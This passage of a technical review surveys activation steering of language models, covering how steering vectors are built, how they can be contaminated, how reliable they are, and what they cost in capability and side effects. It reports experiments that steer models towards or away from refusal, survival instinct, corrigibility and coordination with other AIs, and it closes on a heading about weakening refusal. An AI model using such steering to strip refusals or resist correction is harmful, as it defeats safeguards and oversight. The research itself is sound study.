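Panickssery and colleagues subtract in the opposite order for sycophancy, so their vector points towards the fault and a negative coefficient reduces it.

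Both sides of a contrastive pair are identical up to the answer letter, so the difference between them can come only from the letter and what the model computes after reading it. The difference includes more than the letter itself. When the researchers let the model continue from a sycophantic letter, it wrote reasons for agreeing with the user, even where it would normally disagree. Alex Turner, who worked on the method, explains in a blog post that the activations at this position get the model "ready to explain" its choice.

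Steering worked best at layer 13 of 32 in the smaller model and at layer 14 or 15 in the larger one. Large coefficients made the text worse, so the researchers used only a limited range. With a coefficient of 2 on the sycophancy vector, the smaller model told a user who wanted to eat only dessert that this was a great idea, but with a coefficient of −2 it advised against the diet.

### Other ways to steer

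CAA grew out of a simpler method, Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues published in 2023. As Panickssery and colleagues describe it, the developer takes the difference between the activations on two opposed prompts and adds it at the start of a new text. The method needs no dataset, but it did not work consistently across behaviours or prompts.

Also in 2023, Li and colleagues steered selected attention heads, the parallel components of an attention layer that gather different information from earlier positions. They used simple linear classifiers to find the heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones, then shifted only those outputs, in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones.

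In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that even one attention head in Llama 2 7B Chat can mix useful and harmful components. The head's output consists of 128 numbers. They steered every fourth number separately, and accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose for some numbers and fell for others. Steering the best single number raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.5%, while Li and colleagues' method reached 71.6%. Some of that lead may be luck, since it is the best result of about 32 attempts. In the paper's example, steering this number made "yes" more likely and "yes" was the right answer, so the gain may also partly reflect a general push towards "yes".

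A developer can also remove a direction instead of adding one. If *u* is a vector of length 1 that stands for the fault, removal subtracts exactly as much of *u* as the activation contains:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Suppose this content, *h* · *u*, is 3 on one prompt and 0.5 on another. Adding *u* with a coefficient of −1 leaves 2 and −0.5, too little change on one prompt and too much on the other. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation of CAA, whose shift is the same however much of the behaviour is already present. Removal leaves zero on both prompts, but it has no coefficient to adjust, and zero isn't necessarily the level at which the model behaves normally.

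Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them respond to a recognisable subject or style. The developer looks for a feature that matches the behaviour and uses its direction as *v*. Feng and colleagues point out that ready-made autoencoders exist for only a few model families. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, March 2026) states that sparse autoencoders and several other alternatives had not strongly outperformed the simple difference of averages.

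### What else the average picks up

Suppose activations had only two axes, one for honesty and one for the letter of the answer. Every pair differs by 1 on the honesty axis. On the letter axis, a pair differs by 1 if the corrected answer is option A and by −1 if it is option B. If the corrected answer is A in 80% of the pairs, the average difference on the letter axis is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, and the steering vector is (1, 0.6). If the corrected answer is A in half the pairs, the steering vector is (1, 0).

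Adding the lopsided vector with a coefficient of 2 moves every activation by 2 towards honesty and by 1.2 towards "A". More pairs from the same source would still give a letter component of 0.6. Assigning the letters at random fixes this if there are enough pairs, typically leaving a letter component of about 0.1 with 100 pairs and 0.03 with 1,000. A single pair gives (1, 1) or (1, −1), which is one reason to expect less from Activation Addition, which uses only one pair.

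When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations from their pairs, they could always separate them by letter. They could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. This separation sometimes appeared abruptly. For refusal in the smaller model, it was visible at layer 10 but not at layer 9. A vector from an earlier layer would therefore contain little of the behaviour, however well the developer had balanced the letters.

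The average in CAA has the same form as *μ*, the mean difference that sets the direction of the first DPO step in the log-linear model, so an unbalanced set of pairs can skew both methods. This is an inference from the two formulas, not an experimental result. However, *μ* averages differences in features of the answers, such as length, while CAA averages differences in activations, where an obvious feature of the text may be only weakly represented. CAA uses only the average, whereas DPO's later steps depend on how the features vary together.

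Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured contamination by introducing it deliberately. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the examples into five groups by topic. One set of examples kept the natural mix of topics, while another set of the same size drew about 90% of its examples from one group. They computed each vector as the average activation for a concept minus the average over all concepts.

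With the lopsided set, the vector's cosine similarity to the topic direction reached 0.849, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The vector's benchmark score, which combines expression of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583.

Deleting a direction requires the developer to know about it. Xenos and colleagues propose a method that does not require this knowledge. It finds the directions along which examples of one concept lie far from the common average while examples of the other concepts stay close to it, then keeps only the part of the steering vector that lies along those directions. On the lopsided set, the resulting vector scored 0.543 and had a similarity of 0.071 to the topic direction. The method needs examples of several concepts,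 so a developer with pairs for only one fault would have to collect more data.

Ordinary CAA should suffer less from an uneven mix of topics than the vectors in this experiment did, because both sides of a pair share the question and most of the topic cancels out. Pairing does not remove consistent differences between the two sides, such as the answer letter or, in pairs with full-length answers, the length and tone. Turner adds that a vector may not have the effect its name suggests. A "corrigibility vector", meant to make a model accept changes to its goals, may not produce the kind of corrigibility the developer had in mind.

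### Uneven effects from one prompt to the next

A clean vector can still have the wrong effect on particular prompts. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) applied CAA to 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's opinions, personality and attitude to its own goals. They mainly used two older models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat.

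The researchers steered the model on each question with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. Each time, they recorded the difference between the pre-softmax scores of the answer that matched the behaviour and the other answer. They define steerability as the slope of a line fitted to these differences as the coefficient changes. Suppose the difference on one question rises from −1 to 0.5 to 2 as the coefficient goes from −1 to 0 to 1. The slope is 1.5. On another question, the difference falls from 2 to 1.5 to 1, so the slope is −0.5 and the vector does the opposite of what the developer wants. The average slope is 0.5, and a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that steering works.

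Tan and colleagues found such reversals for every behaviour. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope.

Part of this variation came from the form of the answers. The researchers had randomised which letter went with the behaviour and, where the options were yes and no, which word did, so their vectors should have resembled the (1, 0) of the example. Even with this balancing, the models were easier to steer towards one letter or word than the other. The favoured letter changed with the dataset, and was B in one on corrigibility and A in one on self-awareness. Letter and word together explained a large share of the variation between questions in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

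The researchers also tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. After computing the vectors, they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering mostly worked well on the same datasets as before, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. The vectors carried over somewhat less well when the new instruction had changed the model's behaviour a lot. This suggests that a sycophancy vector computed from mild suggestions may be less effective when a user insists.

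Steerability also depended more on the dataset than on the model, since the datasets that steered well in one model mostly steered well in the other (correlation 0.77). A developer whose vector steers poorly should therefore check the contrastive pairs first.

Raj's results look more reassuring. Across four models and seven behaviours, the effects of steering on the questions used to choose the layer and coefficient agreed closely with its effects on new questions (rank correlation 0.945). But these effects are averages over 68 to 300 questions per behaviour. An average can be stable even if the vector has the wrong effect on many individual prompts, so the two studies don't conflict.

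In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun and colleagues investigated why steering fails. According to Raj's summary, reliability depends on the geometry of the activations in the pairs and on how well the two sides separate. A small example makes this plausible. If every pair in one set differs by 1 on the wanted axis, while in another set half the pairs differ by 5 and half by −3, the average is 1 in both. CAA therefore computes the same vector for both sets, but in the second set it points the wrong way for half of the pairs. Checking the individual differences before averaging them takes very little computation and would reveal the problem.

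### Vectors from corrupted pairs

Synthetic pairs also contain errors, such as swapped labels. Anderson and colleagues deliberately corrupted pairs to test how many errors CAA tolerates. They used three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and six behaviours that can be steered well in those models, such as power-seeking. They computed each vector from 800 pairs and tested it on another 200. Steering mostly kept working until 10 to 20% of the pairs were corrupted. Above that, the result depended on the kind of error.

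Swapping the two answers in a pair reverses the sign of their difference. If 30% of pairs are swapped at random, the average difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times what it was, so the vector loses 60% of its length but keeps its direction. Anderson and colleagues likewise found that swapping made the vectors much shorter but barely changed their direction. They had fixed the coefficient in advance, and they note that adjusting it would undo most of the damage. Replacing pairs with random strings of characters also mainly shortened the vector, but it affected steering less than swapping did.

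Bad pairs do more harm when they shift the vector in the same direction. Anderson and colleagues replaced some pairs with ones for a different behaviour. If the two behaviours are unrelated and equally strong, replacing 30% gives the vector (0.7, 0.3), which is contaminated as in the letter example. In the experiments, the vector turned towards the second behaviour, and steering usually induced some of it, though in a minority of cases, on the two larger models, the second behaviour did not increase. The intended behaviour often changed so little that a developer who tested only that behaviour could miss the contamination. Using about ten times as many pairs made no meaningful difference.

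As a remedy, Anderson and colleagues replaced the ordinary average on each side with a robust one, which gives less weight to activations far from the centre. For random text and swapped answers, steering then worked almost as well as with clean pairs until 40% of the pairs were bad. The robust average was less reliable when the injected behaviour resembled the intended one. In one such case, it gave less weight to the good pairs, and the vector moved closer to the injected behaviour.

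A robust average is also unlikely to remove a spurious feature that appears throughout the dataset, because no pair stands out. Real labelling errors may not be random. If a judge mainly swaps the labels on pairs whose corrected answer is long, the swapped pairs share a feature, and the errors change the vector's direction as well as shrinking it.

### Whether a behaviour is a direction

CAA assumes that a behaviour corresponds to one direction in activation space, the same for every prompt. This is a specific case of the linear representation hypothesis. Tan and colleagues distinguish local from global linearity. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance, so success with small shifts on familiar prompts is weak evidence of global linearity. To be useful, a steering vector has to work on unfamiliar prompts too.

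Some results support the stronger claim. Panickssery and colleagues computed their vectors from single letters, yet the vectors also changed free text. In Turner's post, Claude 2 classified 8% of the smaller Llama's free-text answers as sycophantic. Adding the sycophancy vector raised this to 22%, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 1%. Vectors from layer 13 also worked at several other layers, and vectors from the base model worked on the chat model. In one refusal to help hack an account, the activations for the words "I cannot help" pointed in the direction of the refusal vector, while those for the description of the hacking pointed the other way.

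Other behaviours hardly respond to steering. In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 9B towards six behaviours while a system prompt discouraged them. The table shows the average probability of the answer that matched the behaviour, over 50 test questions. Myopic reward means preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later.

| Behaviour | No steering | Fixed vector, as in CAA | Kernelized steering |
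|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.05% | 33.82% | 43.45% |
| Myopic reward | 1.29% | 49.56% | 58.48% |
| Coordination with other AIs | 8.69% | 39.51% | 40.19% |
| Hallucination | 23.97% | 43.97% | 55.01% |
| Survival instinct | 43.68% | 43.56% | 43.83% |
| Sycophancy | 53.18% | 53.47% | 53.69% |

Kernelized steering replaces the fixed vector with a shift that depends on the current activation. It pulls the activation towards nearby examples of the wanted behaviour and pushes it away from nearby examples of the opposite. This can help where an average fails. For example, if half of the wanted examples lie at −2 on some axis, half lie at 2, and all the unwanted ones lie at 0, both sets average zero, so CAA produces no steering direction.

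Kernelized steering moved sycophancy by only half a percentage point, and two other methods that adapt to the activation did no better, so averaging probably isn't the only cause of the failure. The experiment tested only whether steering could increase sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether a vector could have made this model less sycophantic.

Survival instinct does respond to steering in other models. In Llama 2 13B without a special system prompt, Panickssery and colleagues measured a probability of 28% with a coefficient of −1, 35% without steering and 63% with a coefficient of 1. The corresponding figures for sycophancy were 56%, 63% and 60%. Subtracting the vector reduced sycophancy slightly, but adding the vector did not increase it. With only 50 questions, these small differences could be due to chance, but they are closer to the weak effect in Gemma than to the clear effect on free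 text in Turner's post.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a behaviour might resist steering because the pairs are too few or too poor, because the model doesn't represent the behaviour as a direction, or because what people call one behaviour is several in the model. The last reason is plausible for sycophancy. Panickssery and colleagues took their sycophancy questions from datasets about politics and language research, where agreeing with the user often means sharing an opinion. Agreeing with a user's false claim, such as that London is the capital of France, may involve different activations. A developer can check this by computing one vector from pairs about opinions and another from pairs about facts. If the two point in different directions, a vector averaged over both kinds of pair will fit neither well.

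## What steering does to capabilities and unrelated behaviours

A vector that reliably makes a model less sycophantic also shifts the model's activations when a user asks for a poem or a sum, because the developer adds it at every token of every answer. In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, researchers who have tested such vectors report that steering tends to degrade performance, often substantially. They add that many papers on steering don't measure this loss, or measure it in ways that understate it.

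### Why the damage grows with the coefficient

Later layers extract information by taking inner products between the residual stream and directions stored in their weights. If a unit in a later layer reads the direction *r*, steering changes its input to

$$r \cdot (h + \alpha v) = r \cdot h + \alpha\,(r \cdot v)$$

The input stays the same only if *r* is exactly perpendicular to *v*. Suppose *r* · *v* is 0.25, and the unit detects arithmetic by firing whenever its input exceeds 1. Without steering, ordinary prose gives an input of 0.6 and arithmetic gives 1.5. With a coefficient of 1, the inputs become 0.85 and 1.75, and the unit still fires only on arithmetic. With a coefficient of 2, they become 1.1 and 2, and the unit fires on both.

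A transformer has many such units, and a larger coefficient disrupts more of them. The disturbance also spreads to later positions, because attention at each new token uses activations from earlier tokens that the vector has already shifted. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows. The same vector can therefore be harmless on one prompt and disruptive on another.

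For small coefficients, the change in the model's output follows a simple rule. The KL divergence between the original next-token probabilities and the steered ones is zero when *α* is zero and can never be negative. It therefore starts out flat and then grows with the square of the coefficient:

$$\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\alpha) \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^{\top} F v$$

Here *F* is a matrix that measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to each direction in activation space.

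Measurements in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), taken on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a vector for relying on the text in the prompt, fit this rule closely. Each doubling of the coefficient quadrupled the divergence, from 0.019 at 10 to 0.076 at 20 and 0.303 at 40. A matched random vector caused a little over half as much divergence, so the size of the added vector, regardless of its direction, seems to cause much of the effect.

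Without steering, the model answered 31.6% of questions correctly from memory. Accuracy stayed close to that up to a coefficient of 25, then fell to 29.8% at 30 and 28.2% at 40. Accuracy can hold steady while the answer probabilities shift, because a correct answer is lost only when another answer becomes more likely. At a coefficient of 20, the MMLU score was 2.3 points lower than without steering, but a difference of that size could be due to chance even with 1,000 questions.

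### Steering within a capability budget

Raj measured how strongly a developer can steer with CAA before the loss of capability exceeds a fixed limit. The study covered Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Raj steered each model both towards and away from seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, survival instinct, myopic reward and coordination with other AIs. This gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction.

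For each combination, Raj first chose the layer using only the effect on the behaviour. He then tried coefficients up to 2 in size and kept the one that had the largest intended effect while staying within the budget on three benchmarks: MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. If no coefficient both helped and met the budget, he set it to zero. He then froze the layer and coefficient and tested them on new behaviour and benchmark questions.

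Under Raj's rule, a setting meets a budget of 1 point only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy lies above −1 on all three benchmarks. For example, if a score falls by 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 0.7, the setting fails the 1-point budget but meets the 3-point one. Because the data have to rule out a loss larger than the budget, this rule is much stricter than the check by Chen and colleagues, who rejected a training method only if the data showed a clear loss.

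| Budget | Nonzero settings | Passed both final tests | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Under the 1-point budget, the behaviour still moved as intended in 23 of the 24 nonzero settings, but only 9 stayed within the budget on the new benchmark questions. This is partly because the procedure picks the strongest setting that meets the budget, so many of the chosen settings only just meet it. On new questions, such a setting has at best about an even chance of meeting the budget again. Raj also warns that the low figure may reflect wide confidence intervals as well as real damage.

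Pass rates also differed by model. With a 1-point budget, four of Mistral's five nonzero settings passed, but none of Llama 2's three did. With a 3-point budget, Mistral had the lowest pass rate (8 of 14) and Qwen the highest (12 of 14).

Raj also tested whether the vectors work because of their direction or because any disturbance would change the answers. Across the 109 distinct nonzero settings, steering raised the average probability of the intended answer by 12.4 percentage points. He compared this with three kinds of control vector:

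- random vectors of the same length,
- vectors from the same pairs with the two sides swapped at random,
- random vectors scaled to cause the same KL divergence on prompts about other behaviours.

None of the controls moved the behaviour by more than 1.4 points on average in any model. The last control is the most useful because its vectors disturb unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does, yet leave the target behaviour almost unchanged. The comparison with swapped vectors is less clear-cut for Llama 3.1, where the real vector beat nearly all of them in only 53% of settings. Swapping sides at random leaves some vectors pointing partly along or against the original direction, so individual vectors can have a sizeable effect even though the average effect is near zero.

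### Losses outside the protected benchmarks

A budget limits the damage only to capabilities the developer measures. Raj took the settings chosen under the 3-point budget and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 percentage points. The test used only 64 questions, so each question is worth 1.6 points, and the fall was clear enough to rule out chance in only 14 of the 56 combinations. The average is more reliable than the individual results, but all the combinations were tested on the same 64 questions, so an unusual set of questions would have affected every result.

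One likely reason for the larger loss is that the model has to write out a solution on GSM8K, whereas on the protected benchmarks it only compares answers that are already written. A small drop in accuracy at each step compounds over a long solution. If a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it completes 74% of solutions correctly. At 95.5% per step, it completes only 63%.

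Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability that the model gives each token, so that probability fell by about 6%. The rise correlated strongly with the relative size of the added vector (rank correlation 0.819). The correlation was weaker for the loss on GSM8K (0.572).

The behavioural effects were also weaker on topics other than the one used to compute the vector. Raj computed sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, and vice versa. Sycophancy moved in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but the effect was clear in only nine. When a vector had a clear effect on its original topic, the median effect on the other topic was 46.5% as large. In Mistral, subtracting the language-research vector made answers to political questions slightly more sycophantic.

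In another test, the models wrote free-form answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more of the behaviour, and was not told which ones came from steered models.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

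Raj's steering changed sycophancy as intended in both directions. Refusal fell when he subtracted its vector but didn't rise when he added it. The hallucination score rose slightly whether he added or subtracted its vector. Subtracting it therefore didn't make open-ended answers more truthful, although it had shifted multiple-choice answers as intended in most models.

In Llama 3.1, subtracting the refusal vector produced answers that were still unfinished after 4,096 tokens on 7 of the 24 prompts, and adding the hallucination vector did so on 5. Raj excluded these prompts before scoring, so the averages leave out these failures. The settings had met the 3-point budget, so the three benchmarks did not detect the problem. The scores also depend on a single judge model, which Raj did not check against human ratings.

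### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Steering one behaviour can also change others. Some evaluations, such as *SteeringControl* (2025), steer one behaviour and measure a set of others for unintended changes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured such effects more systematically in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, including empathy, asking for clarification, correcting a user's misconception and writing secure code. They then steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards and away from one at a time and scored the answers on all 67.

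Each vector is the average difference between about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it. Only vectors that changed the behaviour they targeted counted as usable, which left 52 for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. For each usable vector, Ong and colleagues found the widest range of coefficients that still gave coherent text. They then generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each of five coefficients in that range. The prompts included vague requests, coding problems, angry complaints and borderline-harmful questions, to give different behaviours a chance to appear. A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, scored nearly all the behaviours from 1 to 4.

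For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the coefficient changed, and then averaged the slopes over the prompts. If *M<sub>ij</sub>* is the average slope for behaviour *j* when the developer steers behaviour *i*, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is the width of the coefficient range, the size of the effect is

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i\, M_{ij}$$

Suppose the range runs from −0.02 to 0.02, and the score for volunteering advice rises steadily from 2.0 to 2.4 across it. The effect is the slope, 10, times the width, 0.04, or 0.4 points. The effects for all pairs of behaviours form a table, the cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each model's matrix took about 128,000 answers.

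After correcting for multiple tests, Ong and colleagues found a significant effect in 33% of the tested pairs for Gemma-3-4B, 49% for Gemma-3-12B and 50% for Qwen. Developers can therefore expect steering one behaviour to change 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and a few exceeded one point. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative (making unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points.

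Random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, though this was a small check. Together with Raj's controls, this result suggests that side effects have two sources. Adding any large vector disturbs the model's next-token probabilities, but consistent changes in other behaviours seem to come from what the vector contains. A smaller coefficient reduces both, whereas a vector that better isolates the target behaviour would mainly reduce the second.

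Most of the effects fell along a single axis, from elaborate answers with examples, explanations and unrequested suggestions to terse ones. This axis accounted for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. The matrices had fewer than five effective dimensions, compared with 23 to 26 after shuffling. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) similarly proposes that steering one behaviour affects others because different behaviours share parts of the activation space.

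Answer length explained at most 19% of the variation in effects, so the elaboration axis is not simply a measure of length. Overlapping definitions don't account for it either, because the strongest pattern among the 67 scores explained only about 10% of the variance in answers without steering. Roughly half of the significant effects remained largely intact after Ong and colleagues removed this axis, so controlling for elaboration alone is not enough. A developer steering against sycophancy could sensibly start by checking the amount of unrequested advice and explanation.

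The main weakness of these results is that they rely on a judge model. A second judge model ranked the answers very similarly (correlation 0.93), but the only human rater was one of the researchers, whose ratings agreed well with the judge's on just 4 of 15 important behaviours.

### Why similar vectors are a poor guide

Ong and colleagues found that comparing steering vectors often fails to predict side effects. If the vectors for two behaviours point in similar directions, steering towards one should increase the other, and if they are perpendicular, it should have no effect. But among pairs of behaviours that affected each other significantly in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Further tests confirmed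 the opposite effects in nearly all such pairs in the Gemma models and in 46 of 53 in Qwen.

If steering towards A changes B in one direction, but steering towards B changes A in the opposite direction, no symmetric measure can predict both effects correctly. Cosine similarity, for example, is the same from A to B as from B to A, so it predicts the same sign for both effects.

Opposite effects are possible because the direction that induces a behaviour can differ from the direction in which the behaviour shows up in the model. In a two-dimensional example, let *v* be the vector that a developer adds for each behaviour and *r* the direction in which that behaviour shows up.

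| Behaviour | Steering vector *v* | Readout direction *r* |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| B | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

Steering each behaviour raises its own readout by 1, as intended. Steering A also raises B's readout by 1, since (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1, and steering B lowers A's readout by 1, since (0, 1) · (1, −1) = −1. The two steering vectors are perpendicular, so a developer who compared only the vectors would expect no side effects.

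In the experiments, ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in effects on behaviours left out of the fit. The best of several refined versions reached 23%, and the best version varied by model. Raj found a similarly weak link across 1,176 measurements, with a rank correlation of 0.29 between the cosine of two behaviours' vectors and the effect of steering one behaviour on the other. When he ignored the signs, the correlation fell to 0.04, so similarity weakly predicted the direction of a side effect but barely predicted its size.

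The size of the side effects depended far more on the layer. The average side effect in Raj's data was largest about 42% of the way through the model, at 0.036 on a probability scale, compared with 0.006 to 0.016 at the other depths. In three of the four models, the best layers for steering were between 35% and 52% of the way through. A developer who picks the layer with the strongest intended effect may therefore also get large side effects.

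### Forecasting a side effect before steering

Ong and colleagues built a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently, as in the example with *v* and *r*. It needs only 1,288 to 2,039 answers per model, all generated without steering, and works in three steps:

1. For each behaviour, fit a linear probe *r<sub>j</sub>* that predicts the judge's score from the activations a few layers after the point of steering.
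2. Fit a matrix *W* that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steering layer.
3. Pass the steering vector through the matrix and take its inner product with the probe:

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

A positive result predicts that steering behaviour *i* will strengthen behaviour *j*, and a negative result predicts that it will weaken *j*. The predicted effect of steering *i* on *j* can differ from that of steering *j* on *i*. The forecast also covers behaviours that nobody knows how to steer, because a probe only has to detect a behaviour.

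Ong and colleagues tested the forecast on behaviours they had not used to tune it, using only targets that the probes could recognise reliably. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the direction right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50 to 58% of the time.

The new method's advantage over cosine similarity in predicting the direction of effects is much less certain. Cosine similarity got the direction right in 66%, 75% and 67% of cases in its own top tenth of predictions, and the differences between the two methods could be due to chance. When two behaviours affect each other, the two effects usually have the same sign, so a symmetric measure can still be right most of the time. The new method ranked the effects on each behaviour better and has wider coverage.

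The forecast is also poor at finding the largest side effects. Its top tenth of predictions included only about a fifth of the effects in the actual top tenth, although it got the direction of those right at least 90% of the time. A better guide to size was how much a behaviour tends to move when a developer steers anything else. The forecast can help a developer decide what to test, but a behaviour missing from its list may still change a lot.

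### Steering that misses its target

A side effect of steering can be larger than the intended effect. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025), Raedler, Li and colleagues steered models away from social stereotypes. In pretrained models without further training, steering suppressed stereotyped outputs as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. Because an aggregate score can hide this difference, they argue for measuring intervention fidelity, the degree to which an intervention affects a model as intended.

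They suggest that fine-tuning makes activations more anisotropic, meaning more concentrated along a few directions. Different behaviours would then overlap more, so steering against one would also affect the others. This hypothesis can't fully hold for every fine-tuned model, because all four of Raj's models had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, and their vectors still moved the intended behaviours far more than random vectors did. But the result matters for correcting sycophancy, since the models people use are almost always fine-tuned. A developer should check whether sycophantic answers became rarer, not just whether the outputs changed.

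### Steering only where the fault appears

If steering does much of its damage on text that has nothing wrong with it, developers can try not to steer that text. Conditional steering does this by testing the input. CAST, for example, applies the vector only when the model's activations are similar enough to a stored direction for the unwanted content. MERA sets the steering strength according to how far an activation lies from a classifier's boundary. AlphaSteer learns a transformation that should have almost no effect on ordinary inputs.

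Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, introduced DSAS, which adjusts the strength separately at each token and can be combined with different steering methods. Combined with CAA, it gives

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v, \qquad g(h) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

The gate *g* is a number between 0 and 1, produced by a simple classifier with weights *θ* and constant *b*, that estimates how much the activation resembles those from unwanted text. A coefficient of 2 becomes 1.8 at a suspicious token where the gate is 0.9, and 0.1 at an ordinary token where the gate is 0.05. The developer trains one classifier per layer to separate examples of the fault from control texts that steering should leave unchanged. There are no labels for single tokens, so the classifier learns from the average activation of each text.

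Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested the method on toxic language, using just 32 toxic sentences, 32 harmless ones as the goal and 32 other harmless ones as controls. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by no more than 5% and lowering MMLU by no more than 3%. The table shows the toxicity that remained, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
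|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

At these settings, adding the gate to CAA lowered toxicity in every model and caused about the same loss of capability as plain CAA, with MMLU scores within 0.2 points. In the 7-billion-parameter model, CAST left slightly more toxicity than CAA with DSAS but kept MMLU at the original 74.3%, compared with 73.0%. The researchers seem to have chosen the strengths using the same scores they report, without a separate final test like Raj's, so all the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

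In a small demonstration of the gate's effect on unrelated text, researchers steered a model away from the subject of bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man and his two sons. With plain CAA, the story turned into a remark about programming, but with the gate it remained about an old man and his children, even though the coefficient was twice as large.

A developer can also limit the change on ordinary text directly, by training the steering itself with a penalty:

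$$L = L_{\text{steer}} + \gamma\, L_{\text{control}}$$

The first term falls as steering makes activations on unwanted text more like those on good text. The second, weighted by *γ*, is the average squared distance between the activations on control texts with and without steering. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used this loss to train the gates together with LinEAS, a steering method that learns how to rescale and shift each number in the activation vector. Without the second term, the gates stayed close to 1 on all text, which amounts to steering everywhere.

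Training with the penalty raised MMLU by only 0.35 to 0.5 points compared with gates trained separately. Toxicity fell slightly in one model, rose slightly in another and stayed about the same in the third. The penalty protects only text that resembles the controls, so a developer who wanted to prevent losses like those on GSM8K would need to include mathematics problems in the controls.

None of these gating experiments involved sycophancy, which is harder to detect than toxic language. If the question is about the capital of France, "I think the answer is London" and "I think the answer is Paris" differ by one word, but only the first needs correcting. A classifier that detects when users state a belief would turn on steering for both, so the control texts should include users with correct beliefs. Even then, the gate can work only if the model's activations at that layer differ between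 true and false beliefs.

### What small models leave open

The models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 12 billion parameters, and Raj cautions that his results may not hold for larger ones or for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. Larger models may have fewer accidental side effects, because two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√*d*. That is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B and half that for a residual stream four times as wide. But the overlaps that Ong and colleagues measured between behaviours are not random, so extra width may do little to remove them.

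Their own comparison shows no improvement with size. Gemma-3-12B had more significant side effects than Gemma-3-4B (49% of pairs against 33%), and the difference was not due to more sensitive measurement. However, the larger model's text also stayed coherent over a wider range of coefficients, so it may have been steered more strongly. Two models from one family are too few to establish a trend. Measuring a full matrix took roughly 200 GPU-hours per model even for models this small, and most of the largest models are closed, so outside researchers can't steer them.

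## How steering for a harmless purpose can weaken refusal

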